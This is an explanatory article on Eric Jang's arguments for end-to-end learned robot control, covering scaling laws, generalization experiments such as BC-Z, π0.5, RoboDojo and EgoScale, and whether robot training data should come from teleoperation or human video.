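# Eric Jang on scaling laws, data and the path to general-purpose robots

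## Who Eric Jang is and why Jang prefers learning to hand-written robot software

Eric Jang is a robotics researcher who argues that robots will become general-purpose much as language models did, by training on large and varied data. Jang thinks one neural network should learn the whole path from camera image to motor command, because no team of engineers can write rules for everything that happens in a kitchen. The remaining problem is mostly finding the right data, and Jang has changed position on that, most recently in September 2026.

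Jang studied applied mathematics and computer science at Brown University and joined Google's robotics group in 2016, working there on grasping, door opening and BC-Z, a project on copying human demonstrations. In 2022, Jang moved to Halodi Robotics, which then had about forty people in Norway and two in Texas. Jang was the only employee in California and worked for some months from a garage. The company later renamed itself 1X Technologies and now makes NEO, a humanoid robot for the home. Jang built up its AI team as vice president. *Leaving 1X* (2026) announced Jang's departure in January 2026 and plans to study for a few months.

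At the time of Dwarkesh Podcast's May 2026 interview, *Eric Jang*, Jang was on sabbatical and rebuilding AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, with AI coding tools and about $10,000 of donated computing. By September, Jang was writing about robots again. In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, Jang (2026) predicted that robots' abilities would improve rapidly and steadily, and dropped an earlier belief that home robots need millions of hours of data from remotely steered robots.

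Until January 2026 Jang had a commercial stake in the case for learned robot software. 1X was hiring staff and seeking customers on the promise that learned behaviour would run a home robot, and Jang's essays from the period sometimes also advertise the company. *Ultra Instinct*, a July 2025 piece on reaction speed in AI, includes a recruitment link and ends with the hope that your grandmother's favourite AI will be a robot from 1X. But Jang had already made the core argument in 2021, at Google, before joining 1X.

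### Two ways to program a robot

A *policy* is the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. For decades engineers have built it as a *classical pipeline* with three parts. Perception works out the state of the world (such as where a cup is), planning decides what to do, and control converts the plan into motor commands. *End-to-end learning* replaces all three with a single network that maps raw sensor data to actions, with no hand-written stages in between.

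There are two main ways to train such a network. In *imitation learning*, also known as behaviour cloning, it copies recorded demonstrations. Many of these come from *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer logs the camera images and the commands. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot tries things without being shown what to do, and training makes behaviour that earns a reward for success more likely. Both methods aim for *generalization*, meaning good performance in situations not in the training data.

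Some other terms come from language models. *Pretraining* is broad training on a large dataset, and *post-training* is the narrower training that follows, for a particular use. A *scaling law* is a measured relationship between a model's performance and the amount of data, the size of the model or the amount of computation. Typically the error falls by a fixed fraction each time the data grows tenfold, so researchers can use a few small training runs to predict the result of a large one.

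### The case from speech, bees and cows

Jang argued for end-to-end learning in a talk at a Brown University symposium in March 2021. The text of the talk, *Science and Engineering for Learning Robots* (2021), begins with speech recognition. Engineers used to build a separate module for each step of transcription: splitting the audio into short segments, detecting phonemes, grouping phonemes into words, and grouping words into sentences. Then they combined the steps into one network, which did far better when given a lot of data and computation. Vision and language processing went the same way, and Jang argued that robotics should be no different. Google already had working examples. QT-Opt, a grasping system, could pick up objects it had never encountered, using one ordinary colour camera and the current position of the arm, and another policy had learned to open doors from demonstrations.

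The precedent is weaker than it looks, partly because people had already put text and photographs online in bulk, but nobody had left billions of records of what a robot hand should do next. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Jang described another difficulty that transcription software doesn't face. A gust of wind or a slippery wheel can push a robot off course, and it then needs data on how to get back. A robot's mistake changes what it sees next, whereas a mistake in one audio clip doesn't affect the next clip. Jang granted in the same conversation that large robot models scatter when plotted together, without the clean trend that language models show. Jang thinks this is because robotics teams have been pursuing particular abilities and have not yet had to use computation efficiently.

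Since then, the link between language and robotics has become more than an analogy. In September 2026 Jang pointed to GPT 6 Astra and Fable 5.1, general-purpose language models that had started to do robot tasks quite competently and zero-shot (without training examples of the task). Two months later, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers onto other teams as its general models began to run robots. The reorganization is one company's bet and doesn't measure how well the models perform. But if language models can do some of a robot's work, the shortage of robot data matters less than it seemed to in 2021.

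Jang's next argument comes from animal behavior. In experiments from Mandyam Srinivasan's laboratory, honeybees flew into small holes with a spiral pattern painted on the wall. The bees slowed down as they approached by keeping the image expanding at a constant rate. The relative rate of expansion equals speed divided by distance, v/d, so if the bee holds it at a constant k, its speed is k × d, which shrinks with the distance and is close to zero on arrival. The bee never needs to know its speed or its distance. When the experimenters spun the spiral, which makes the image seem to expand faster or slower, the bees changed speed predictably. People catching a ball use a similar shortcut. They reach it by moving so that it stays at the same point in their field of view, not by computing its trajectory.

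This is good evidence that an animal can go from seeing to acting with no map of the world in between. It is poor evidence for *learning*, because an engineer could write either rule by hand in a line or two of code. Jang acknowledged that the bee's method may not be a general framework and may only be enough for what a honeybee has to do.

Jang relies more on the claim that people can't write down what they know how to do. Jang compared intelligence to an iceberg, with the part that words can describe above the water and nearly all the skill below it. People asked why a picture shows a cow will mention a nose, ears, black-and-white spots and a field, but that is a justification after the fact. A network that recognizes cows reliably contains patterns that nobody can put into words. If people could state such skills clearly, Jang reasoned, programmers would type in the statement and wouldn't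 need machine learning.

### Jam on toast

The talk's example is spreading jam on toast. A programmer starts with one subroutine to hold the slice in place and another to spread the jam, then divides the second into scooping, depositing and spreading. The plan looks tidy on a whiteboard but doesn't cover everything that can go wrong. The bread may still be soft because nobody plugged in the toaster. The knife may come up with jam on it even though something on the robot has broken, and the program carries on because it never checks. There may not be enough jam in the jar, or the slice may be the last of the loaf, lying crust side up.

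Each of these needs a branch in the code, and the combinations multiply quickly. Twenty yes-or-no conditions make more than a million possible situations. Jang imagined ending up with a million lines of code that amount to a state machine of reality, a list of every condition the world can be in and the moves between them, and called the attempt "utterly hopeless". With learning, the data covers the odd cases, so engineers don't have to write code for each one. They specify the goal, such as getting some jam on the toast, and the robot learns through training how to deal with the rest.

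The number of cases does multiply, but a million is the worst case. A competent programmer writes the check for an empty jar only once, because the response is the same whatever the state of the bread. The code multiplies only where conditions interact. A learned policy still faces rare cases. It can handle the end of a loaf only if its training data includes some loaf ends or the network generalizes from other bread, and how far networks generalize has to be tested by experiment.

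Jang acknowledged that classical control still beat end-to-end learning on some tasks in 2021, and that neither approach was close to being able to tidy a home. Jang described the trade-off in Bayesian terms. The stronger your prior, meaning what you assume before seeing any data, the less data you need. A hand-coded model of a robot arm's geometry is one such prior, so a company with little data has good reason to keep some hand-coded models. Jang still chose end-to-end learning, on the hypothesis that growing supplies of data and computation would let machines search for better programs than people can write.

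Learned systems also break in their own ways. If engineers change the code that moves the arm, a policy trained on recordings made under the old code can get worse even if the policy is unchanged. Jang once traced a fault to a demonstration in which the robot did nothing for five minutes, probably because the operator had left the recording running. This is why Jang told the audience to spend less effort on new algorithms and more on data. Jang cited Tesla's driver-assistance researchers, who had found that training the same network design on ten times the data beat any incremental improvement in the design.

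### "Just Ask for Generalization"

Seven months later, Jang turned this preference into a rule about training methods in *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021). It starts from the claim that large amounts of diverse data matter more to generalization than clever model design. If that is right, training methods should be judged by how fast they can feed diverse data into a big enough network.

Supervised learning, where every example comes with its right answer, is very good at this. Training is stable and processes tens of thousands of examples at a time, and large networks can memorize their whole dataset and still keep improving on new cases. Imitation learning is supervised learning in which the example is what the robot saw and the answer is what the demonstrator did.

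If a robot is trained on millions of tasks by reinforcement learning, the goal is to maximize R(θ), the total reward that a policy with network weights θ earns in an attempt, averaged over all starting situations s₀. Nobody supplies the right action, so the robot has to estimate by trial two things that a policy copying an expert doesn't need: how good its current policy is, and which change in its actions would help. Measuring how good the policy is takes many attempts even for a single task. At a true success rate of 50 percent, 1,000 attempts still leave a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. To find a change that helps, the robot also has to try different actions.

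Jang estimates that an equally reliable training step takes roughly H(s₀) × H(a) times as many rollouts, or complete attempts. H stands for entropy, a measure of how spread out the possibilities are. For N equally likely outcomes, it is the logarithm of N. So H(s₀) grows with the variety of starting situations and H(a) with the variety of actions. Jang calls the estimate hand-wavy, and its value depends on the unit of entropy, which a true multiplier's couldn't. A million equally likely starting situations and a thousand equally likely actions give a factor of about 200 with entropy in bits, but about 95 in nats, the other common unit. The formula therefore shows what increases the number of rollouts needed, but not by how much. The extra rollouts are needed at every update, and Jang notes that OpenAI's team for the video game Dota needed millions of examples per step to keep the noise down.

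A bigger gap in the comparison is that Jang's estimate accounts for the disadvantage of learning without labels but not the expense of getting them. It assumes an expert who supplies the right action for free. For a home robot, that expert is likely to be a person teleoperating it, who must be paid and doesn't always show the best way to do the job.

One could instead apply reinforcement learning to old recordings alone. Such methods train a network to predict how much reward each action will lead to, but part of the training target is the network's own prediction for the next moment, so errors can compound. Jang's colleagues tried several variants on large robot problems and found them harder to get working than plain behaviour cloning. Jang had first-hand experience with this kind of method through QT-Opt, the grasping system presented as a success in the March talk, which learned from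 recorded attempts in much the same way.

Jang proposed training a network on many behaviours, good and bad, and then asking it for the one you want. His method keeps all the recordings, including failures, and labels each with a description g of the result, such as a score, a skill level or a sentence like "opened the drawer". The network learns to predict the action a from the situation s and the description, written p(a | s, g). When the robot is at work, its user supplies the description of the behaviour they want. A clumsy attempt at one task may therefore serve as a decent demonstration of another. The method had already had some successes. For example, the team that built AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, found that imitating players of all levels, with their skill as an input, worked better than imitating only the experts.

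A network that has seen only mediocre performances may fail when asked for a perfect one, because it has to extrapolate. Jang's answer was a method named D-REX, which adds noise to a mediocre policy, on the assumption that noise makes it worse, and trains a second network to rank the attempts. The ranking remained accurate for attempts better than any in its training data. This is encouraging, though recognizing a better performance is much easier than producing one.

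### What reasoning models changed

In *As Rocks May Think*, from February 2026, Jang credits reinforcement learning with teaching language models to reason, a result that the 2021 essay had not led anyone to expect. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the training method for its model R1-Zero. The method starts with a strong pretrained model, which attempts mathematics problems, programming tasks and logic puzzles. Fixed rules score the answers, and training reinforces whatever led to the right ones. Apart from some rewards for format and language, nobody supervises the steps in between. R1-Zero reasoned well but wrote badly, so DeepSeek needed four more stages of training, alternating supervised learning with reinforcement learning, to make a model people could use comfortably.

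As an outsider to the big laboratories, Jang can only guess why this had not worked earlier. Most importantly, the pretrained model had to be good enough to produce a coherent line of reasoning now and then, or there would have been nothing to reinforce. It also had to learn from its own latest attempts rather than from a stock of good examples. Fixed rules, rather than a learned model, had to judge those attempts, and someone had to pay for the computation behind a great many long ones. Jang concludes that an algorithm that fails from a weak starting point may still succeed from a strong one.

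This is a change from 2021, when Jang asked whether anyone needs reinforcement learning to improve from experience and suggested that supervised learning might take over the job. In the 2026 account, imitating good reasoning fell short. Jang also became less optimistic about prompting. Clever wording had seemed a promising way to draw ability out of a model, and in the 2021 essay Jang looked forward to prompts that would simply instruct a network to generalize. By 2026 Jang considered prompt engineering a dead end, because it could only draw on whatever reasoning ability pretraining had happened to leave in the network, and there wasn't enough.

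The argument about efficiency still holds, but it now applies mainly where success is rare. Jang gave the Dwarkesh Podcast an example from Go, in which two equally strong programs play 100 games of 300 moves and one wins 51 to 49 because of a single good move. Only one of the 30,000 moves is worth learning from. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, made the same point with information theory. By his formulas, showing an untrained model the right next word out of 100,000 candidates conveys about 17 bits of information, while marking its random guess right or wrong conveys less than a thousandth of a bit on average. When the model guesses right half the time, both methods convey exactly one bit. Pretraining matters so much because it moves the model from rare success towards that rate.

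Jang's taste has changed less than the verdict on reasoning suggests. Jang admires AlphaGo's training method, in which a search finds a better choice of moves for each position and the network then learns to predict that choice, so all of the training is supervised learning. In the February essay, Jang also speculates that simpler methods based on self-imitation could catch up, now that the base models are stronger.

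The new conditions will be harder to meet in robotics. A computer can attempt thousands of mathematics problems at once and check the answers by rule. Each attempt at folding a shirt takes a robot real time, and then someone has to judge the result and crumple the shirt again. Simulation helps because, as Jang pointed out in 2021, it turns computation into data. The team Jang led at 1X worked on reinforcement learning for whole-body control, where a fall is easy to detect. For folding and tidying, trial and error has to start with a policy that already succeeds fairly often, and that policy has to come from pretraining and demonstrations.

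## What experiments show about generalization, and why it is hard to measure

Jang's early conviction that robots can generalize from varied demonstrations is based on BC-Z, a project that ran at Google from 2018 to 2021. Seven operators with virtual-reality controllers recorded about 125 hours of demonstrations on 12 robots, 25,877 demonstrations of 100 tasks (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022, *BC-Z*). Each robot stood at a table with 6 to 15 household objects and performed tasks such as wiping a tray or putting a sponge in a bowl.

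The operators performed 11,108 of the demonstrations from start to finish. For the rest, a partly trained policy attempted the task while an operator watched, took over when it was about to fail, and then handed control back. The team retrained the policy on the corrected attempts and repeated the process through 16 versions. The corrected attempts include examples of recovering from mistakes, which flawless demonstrations lack. With the total number of recordings held fixed, replacing half of the full demonstrations with corrected attempts raised the success rate from 27 to 53 percent on one task, and from 23 to 47 percent on a set of eight.

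The team then gave the robot tasks for which it had no demonstrations. The headline result of 44 percent success on 24 unseen tasks leaves out the tasks on which the robot never succeeded. That figure matches the trials with only one unneeded object on the table. Over all 28 tasks with published results, the average was 38 percent in that setting and 32 percent with four or five unneeded objects. These success rates are low by today's standards. At the time, robots could sometimes handle new objects but still struggled with new tasks.

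The robot also succeeded only 40 percent of the time on tasks it had trained on, so novelty seems to have reduced its success rate fairly little. Most failures happened in the last centimetre, when the gripper didn't close or didn't let go. A policy trained only on the 1,000 demonstrations of putting a bottle in a ceramic bowl succeeded 5 percent of the time, while the policy trained on all the data reached 52 percent. The second policy had about 25 times as much data, so the improvement could have come from the variety of tasks, the amount of data, or both.

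### Borrowing generalization from language

In *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization* (2021), Jang used BC-Z to argue more broadly that a language model can supply the generalization that robot data lacks. Anyone who understands "Bob ate pizza" and "Alice ran home" also understands "Bob ran home". A robot needs the same ability to recombine actions and objects, and Jang proposed getting it from a language model, which had already learned it from text.

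Jang's example was a BC-Z robot that put a bottle in a tray, though it had never trained on that instruction or even seen the two objects in the same scene. A pretrained sentence encoder turned each instruction into 512 numbers for the policy, with similar numbers for similar meanings. The policy had trained on other instructions about bottles and about trays, so the numbers for the new instruction were somewhat similar to ones from its training. The published results give no success rate for this task. In similar tasks, with four or five unneeded objects on the table, the robot put a bottle in a red bowl 75 percent of the time and a white sponge in a tray 40 percent.

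The team also tried replacing the sentence with a video of a person doing the new task. This worked only 4 percent of the time, and even that required training the video network to produce numbers like those for the matching sentence. So language did help, but when Jang and colleagues replaced the sentences for training tasks with plain task labels, success hardly changed (42 percent against 40). They concluded that the weak point was the part of the network that moves the arm. Language could help the robot reach for the right objects, but it still needed robot data to learn how to grip them.

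The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that GPT-2, an early language model, was "a model of word usage, not a model of ideas". Jang replied that the meaning of a word is just how people use it, and that even if there were some further meaning, nobody could write it down formally. This second point applies the argument about recognizing cows to words.

This argument works better as a defence of machine learning than as a theory of meaning. BC-Z didn't need a formal definition of a tray, which supports Jang. But it needed more than word usage, because the robot learned what a tray looks like from camera images in demonstrations labelled with the word.

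### How many homes?

The same essay raises the question of how many homes you have to collect data in before a robot can wash dishes in any home. BC-Z had one relevant result, from a separate policy for opening doors. Trained on 12,000 demonstrations in 24 meeting rooms and another 36,000 in simulation, the policy succeeded on 94 percent of attempts at doors it hadn't trained on. But a single result can't show how success changes with the number of rooms.

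Researchers at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes measured this in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They recorded demonstrations with UMI, a hand-held gripper that has a camera and can be used without a robot. One task was to pour water from a bottle into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster, and another was to place a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, they recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in every place.

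They then trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 places and tested each policy in eight new places, with two new objects per place. To limit bias, testers ran the policies in random order from identical starting positions. The testers awarded points for each step of the task, so partial success counted. The whole project took more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot trials.

The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law. For N places, each with its own object, it was about 1.07 × N^−0.58 for pouring and 1.26 × N^−0.68 for the mouse. Doubling the number of places therefore removed a third or slightly more of the remaining shortfall. More demonstrations in the same place helped at first, but stopped helping beyond about 50 per place. With 32 places and 50 demonstrations in each, the robot's success rate in new places was 85 percent for pouring and 92.5 percent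 for the mouse. The same approach gave 87.5 percent for folding towels and 90 percent for unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for those two tasks in one afternoon.

So one answer to Jang's question is 32 places, for a robot that does a single short task and fails about one time in ten. By the team's formula, a score of 99 percent on the mouse task would take 1,191 places, and the corresponding formula for pouring gives about 3,200. Neither estimate deserves much trust, because each curve is fitted to six data points and has no term for errors that more places can't fix. The pouring formula is only a rough guide even within the range of the data. At 32 places it predicts a shortfall of 14 percent, but the policy trained with 50 demonstrations per place fell short by only 8 percent.

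Washing dishes is also a much longer task than any of the four. If a job has ten steps and each succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds about 35 percent of the time. Because the team trained a separate policy for each task, the experiment couldn't show how many tasks a robot has to learn before it can do a new one.

Physical Intelligence came closer to real housework with *π0.5* (2025), a model that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Its researchers trained versions on data from between 3 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct samples the same, and tested them in mock homes on jobs such as putting dishes in the sink and making a bed. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. At 104, it was about as good as that of a control model trained in the test homes themselves. Training in about a hundred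 locations had therefore removed most of the disadvantage of working in a new home, though the robot still made the kinds of mistakes it would make in a familiar one. The result also depended on a lot of other training data, including recordings from other kinds of robots, and a model trained on the 104 locations alone did much worse.

The number of homes also matters less if the objects in them are all alike. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), researchers further trained an existing policy on up to 16 scenes containing the same object. Success in unseen scenes rose by 36.5 percentage points with one training method and 31 with another. On unseen objects, both methods made the policy worse than before, and only one recovered as the number of scenes grew.

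The power law may not even be the right curve. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) compares four types of curve on two tasks, throwing away rubbish and fetching a drink, and concludes that the gains from more varied objects level off. A power law still fits fairly well, but for the rubbish task the 95 percent confidence interval for the exponent runs from −0.99 to −0.53. Across that range, cutting the remaining shortfall to a tenth takes between 10 and 77 times as many objects.

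### Counting trials

Such wide ranges are hard to avoid because each data point requires someone to run a robot repeatedly. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports a meta-analysis of 327 papers, which found that robot performance generally improves as a power law in data, model size and computation. But controlled studies remain rare, and most success rates on real robots come from tens or hundreds of trials.

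In September 2021, Jang calculated how precisely repeated trials measure a robot's success rate. If a robot succeeds with probability p, the standard error after n trials is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. At 50 percent success and 5,000 trials, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5000), or about 0.007, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly plus or minus 1.4 percentage points (Jang wrote 1.3). Few robotics experiments come close to 5,000 trials. BC-Z had 10 or 20 for many of its unseen tasks, and at 50 percent success even 20 trials leave a standard error of 11 percentage points.

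Comparing two policies takes even more trials, because both success rates are uncertain. If both rates are near 50 percent, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference d at the 5 percent significance level requires about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / d² trials per policy. That is about 390 trials per policy for a ten-point difference and about 39,000 for a one-point difference. Fewer trials are needed when robots are more reliable, but distinguishing a 98 percent success rate from 99 percent still takes about 2,300 per policy. These figures are for a single set of conditions, and a general-purpose robot has to work in thousands.

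This changed Jang's mind about simulation. Jang had been somewhat ideologically opposed to it because the real world is messy and varied without anyone having to program it. If you want a robot to play with a Rubik's cube, you can buy one and put it on the table, whereas a realistic simulated cube may take weeks to program. The BC-Z team therefore did most of its work on real robots.

Measuring progress became harder once the robots started to work. A handful of trials is enough to show that a robot has gone from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding. After that, success rates tend to rise one percentage point at a time, and confirming each point takes thousands of trials, with a person putting the objects back after every one. Testing a cooking robot only on banana bread would save effort but could hide a decline at stir-fry. A simulated kitchen can be reset without a person, but Jang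 thought simulators were too tidy and too unlike reality. He suggested learning them from recorded data rather than building every object by hand.

### A learned simulator at 1X

Jang's team at 1X later built a world model. Monas and Jang (2024), in *1X World Model*, gave another reason for building it: a policy for folding T-shirts got worse over 50 days. They explained that small changes in background or lighting can have this effect even when the policy's weights stay the same. A score from last month may therefore be little help in judging whether this month's policy is better, because the room has changed slightly since the test.

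A world model is a network that predicts what a robot will see next, given the robot's actions. To test a policy, 1X starts the model from real camera images, feeds in the actions the policy chooses, and gets back a short video of the likely result and an estimate of whether the attempt will succeed. 1X can test every policy from exactly the same situation, including one in which a robot failed in a customer's home. In videos from early versions of the model, objects changed shape or disappeared, and a plate stayed in the air after the gripper let go.

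By June 2025, 1X reported a high correlation between predicted and real success (1X, 2025). Its technical report supports this with graphs but gives no correlation coefficient. The graphs show that versions of a policy that score clearly higher in the world model also tend to do better on the robot, although the size of the difference doesn't always match. On one task, moving objects between shelves, the world model correctly predicted success or failure in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding recordings of a different grasping task raised that to 71 percent.

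1X calculates that even a model with 70 percent accuracy can pick the better of two policies 90 percent of the time if their real success rates differ by 15 points. This is plausible given enough simulated attempts, which are easier to run than robot trials. If the model is equally accurate on successes and failures, a real gap of 15 points shrinks to 6 in its predictions, and choosing correctly 90 percent of the time takes about 230 simulated attempts per policy.

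More attempts don't help if the errors are biased in one direction, as they were at first. Without enough examples of failure, the model's predictions were too optimistic and sometimes moved objects to where the robot could grasp them more easily. Failures that operators staged were too obvious to correct this bias. Correcting it required recordings of policies failing on their own.

Unfamiliar objects are a more serious problem. The model couldn't correctly predict what would happen to a plant that was missing from its training data. With too little data on an air fryer, it treated the tray and the body as one piece and predicted that pulling the tray would drag the whole appliance off the counter. The world model is least reliable for homes and objects that 1X has no data on, which is where 1X most needs its predictions.

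### RoboDojo

Developers usually choose the tests for their own robots, which makes claims of generality hard to compare. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 policies from companies and universities on the same 42 simulated tasks, and 10 of those policies on 18 tasks with real robot arms. For comparison, people did the same tasks by steering the robots.

| Test | Policies tested | Best policy | Human operators |
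|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, average over five abilities | 30 | 8.8% | 76.0% |
| Simulation, unseen instructions only | 30 | 1.7% | 79.8% |
| Real robots | 10 | 12.8% | 100% |

The policies were especially weak at generalizing to new goals, which Jang had hoped language would make possible. In the tests with unseen instructions, every policy succeeded less than 2 percent of the time, even though the training data included the skills and only the goal was new. Changing the scene also lowered scores sharply. The policy with the best overall result in simulation scored 22 out of 100 in standard scenes, but 1.6 after the researchers changed the background, lighting, clutter and objects.

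π0.5 had the best result on the real robots, so the same model could cope with new homes in its maker's tests and still fail almost nine times out of ten here. The training data explains at least part of the difference. Chen and colleagues provided 100 demonstrations per task, about 18 hours in total for the real robots, whereas *π0.5* used about 400 hours from mobile robots in its household tests and much more from other sources. RoboDojo measures how far a pretrained policy gets with a little new data on deliberately hard tasks. The human operators had an advantage too, with more than 1,000 hours of practice each and a part in recording the training data.

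Even so, small samples don't explain the gap between the policies and people. When the team repeated the real-robot tests for three policies, the standard deviation of the overall success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish the policies' performance from people's, but not to detect a one-point improvement, which would take 39,000 trials per policy. The team's equipment runs 180 trials in about 3.4 hours, so testing each policy would take a month of running day and night.

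Most developers will therefore keep choosing policies in simulation, as Jang recommended, but the rankings give some reason for caution. Among the ten policies in both tests, InternVLA-A1 came eighth in simulation and second on the real robots. The two sets of tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that the simulator is inaccurate, but anyone using the simulated results to pick a few policies for real trials would probably have dropped InternVLA-A1.

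## Where the training data should come from: teleoperated robots or human video

Jang used to believe that home robots need millions of hours of teleoperated data from customers' homes. This idea followed the example of Tesla, which improves its driver-assistance software with recordings from customers' cars. By September 2026, he expected robots to learn most of what they need from other data, above all video of people working with their hands.

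Jang's team at 1X had started with the older method, teleoperation, in which an operator in a virtual-reality headset looked through the robot's cameras and steered its body. In *Data Collection for Embodied Learning and Smart Behavior* (2023), 1X explained that teleoperation also shows whether a robot can learn a task at all. If a person can do the task with only the robot's sensors, those sensors supply enough information for a network to do it too. Quick demonstrations are best, because predicting the actions in a 2-second recording of someone opening a door is much easier than predicting those in a 20-second one.

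The operators also trained the skills themselves. Jang's engineers built a general base model from demonstrations on 30 of 1X's wheeled EVE robots. The operators then picked a task, recorded demonstrations, fine-tuned the model and recorded more wherever it failed. They quickly learned how good their data was and how much of it a task needed. Jang wrote in *All Roads Lead to Robotics* (March 2024) that, as far as he knew, 1X was the first robotics company to work this way.

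This gets more out of each hour of teleoperation but doesn't add any hours. A thousand robots, each teleoperated for 8 hours a day on 250 days a year, would produce 2 million hours of data a year. Thirty robots would take 33 years to collect as much. Tesla doesn't have this problem because its customers are driving anyway, whereas people have no reason of their own to wash dishes by teleoperating a robot. Abhishek Gupta, a robot-learning researcher, made a similar point in a talk, *A Data Diet for Robot Learning*: collections of text and images grew without anyone setting out to build them, while robot data takes deliberate effort. People who wear head-mounted cameras while doing their own chores may be the closest equivalent to Tesla's drivers.

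### Why Jang doubted the substitutes

One reason for doubt came from RoboCat, a DeepMind model that could control several kinds of robot arm. Its developers also tested whether pretraining on web images could replace pretraining on robot data. They took 59 vision models trained on very large image collections, fine-tuned them on individual robot tasks, and tried the best two on real robots. These did reasonably well in simulation, but on real robots, Jang wrote in June 2023, they were "pretty terrible" compared with RoboCat, which had trained on robot data from scratch. Jang concluded that data from real robots would stay valuable for the foreseeable future. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert similarly argued in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?* (2023) that robotics teams would have to build their datasets themselves, and that learning control from YouTube videos was still too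 far off.

RoboCat's result supports a narrower conclusion. A model trained on web images may be able to recognize a gear, but it hasn't been trained to predict movements. Jang suspected that this was the problem, and that pretraining had to include a wide variety of actions. RoboCat also benefited from data recorded on other types of robot, so pretraining data didn't have to come from the robot that would use it.

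Jang was wary of relying on any single robotics result. RoboCat's success rate at one assembly task rose from 38 to 64 percent when the team fixed the task board in the middle of the workspace. Jang thought a choice like this probably mattered more than most differences between the methods researchers were testing, and called robotics research, including Jang's own, largely unreproducible.

Video of people at work contains movement, and people do chores several times faster than a teleoperated robot, so an hour of video shows more chores than an hour of teleoperation. But in *Motor Physics* (August 2024), Jang warned that a robot may be unable to copy those movements safely at human speed.

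The reason is the gearing. A spinning wheel has kinetic energy ½Iω², where ω is its speed of rotation and I is its moment of inertia. For a solid disc of mass m and radius r, I is ½mr². A 3 kg wheel with a radius of 0.4 metres, turning at 5 radians per second, therefore has 3 joules, about the energy of a small dog trotting into you. If two 1.5 kg wheels of the same radius replace it, with a 10:1 gear between them, the motor's wheel turns ten times as fast as the one that moves the arm. The arm moves at the same speed as before, but because energy grows with the square of speed, the slow wheel has 1.5 joules and the fast one has 150. All of that energy has to be absorbed when the arm hits something. With a 100:1 gear, the total is about 15,000 joules.

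The example exaggerates the danger, because it gives the motor a wheel as big and heavy as the arm's. A more realistic rotor, weighing 200 grams with a radius of 2 centimetres, would have only about 5 joules of kinetic energy at a gear ratio of 100:1. Jang was also making the case for 1X's lightly geared motors. Still, the energy rises with the square of the gear ratio, and a heavily geared robot may have to work more slowly than the person in the video. Jang expected that to cause problems in tasks with a lot of contact, such as folding clothes.

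### Learning from people's hands

By September 2026 Jang thought robots could acquire general ability from broad data quite unlike their own, then learn to control their bodies from a small amount of robot data in post-training. This departs from the usual assumption in machine learning that a model needs plenty of data from the setting where it will work, or at least data that covers that setting.

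Jang traced how the broad data has come from sources less and less like the target robot. In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment project used teleoperated recordings from other robots. In 2025, Sunday Robotics used hand-held grippers similar to UMI. In 2026, Nvidia and the company Dyna turned to *egocentric video*, recorded from the viewpoint of a person doing a task. Ordinary web video may be the next source.

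Nvidia's project gives the most detailed evidence for the egocentric step. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a vision-language-action model, the same type as π0.5, on 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. Software estimated the camera's movement and the positions of 21 points on each hand. The team converted these estimates into wrist movements and the joint angles of a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. Every moment of video was therefore paired with an approximate robot action, which the web images in the RoboCat comparison had lacked.

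The second stage needed only about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot data. People and robots did 344 tabletop tasks in similar scenes with matching cameras, so the model could learn how human movements correspond to the robot's. Finally, the team fine-tuned the model on each test task, using 20 teleoperated demonstrations for rolling up a shirt and 100 for each of the others, which were taking one card from a deck and sorting it, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps, and transferring liquid with a syringe.

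To measure the effect of the video, the researchers skipped the second stage and varied the amount of pretraining. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. It rose by about 0.09 with each doubling and showed no sign of levelling off.

The model's error in predicting human hand movements also fell steadily. Zheng and colleagues fit it with 0.024 − 0.003 ln D, where they define D as the number of hours. But that definition would make the squared error negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula works if D is in *thousands* of hours, in which case the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range they tested. Even then, the fitted error would reach zero at very roughly 3 million hours, so the improvement has to slow down before that.

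With the second stage included, the robot could learn a new task from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones per object. It succeeded 88 percent of the time at folding a shirt and 55 percent at unscrewing water bottles. Models that skipped either of the first two stages failed. The second stage included other kinds of folding, so the shirt task wasn't entirely new.

These results show that human video can greatly reduce the robot data needed for skilled handwork. They provide less evidence about homes, which were the reason for Jang's original plan. The robot worked at a table with its base fixed, on tasks it had demonstrations for, and only 9.5 percent of the video came from homes. The best evidence on unfamiliar homes still comes from π0.5, which learned partly from mobile robots.

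### The 2026 data mix

Jang estimates that robotics companies now train on a fairly standard mixture of data. The hours below are Jang's order-of-magnitude estimates. The last column gives the number of people or robots needed to collect them in a year, at 2,000 hours each.

| Data | Hours | Needed to collect it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric video | 1 to 9 million | 500 to 4,500 people |
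| Hand-held grippers | 100,000 to 900,000 | 50 to 450 people |
| Teleoperated robots, possibly of several types | 10,000 to 90,000 | 5 to 45 robots |
| High-quality demonstrations on the target robot | 1 to 9 | 1 robot, for a day or two |

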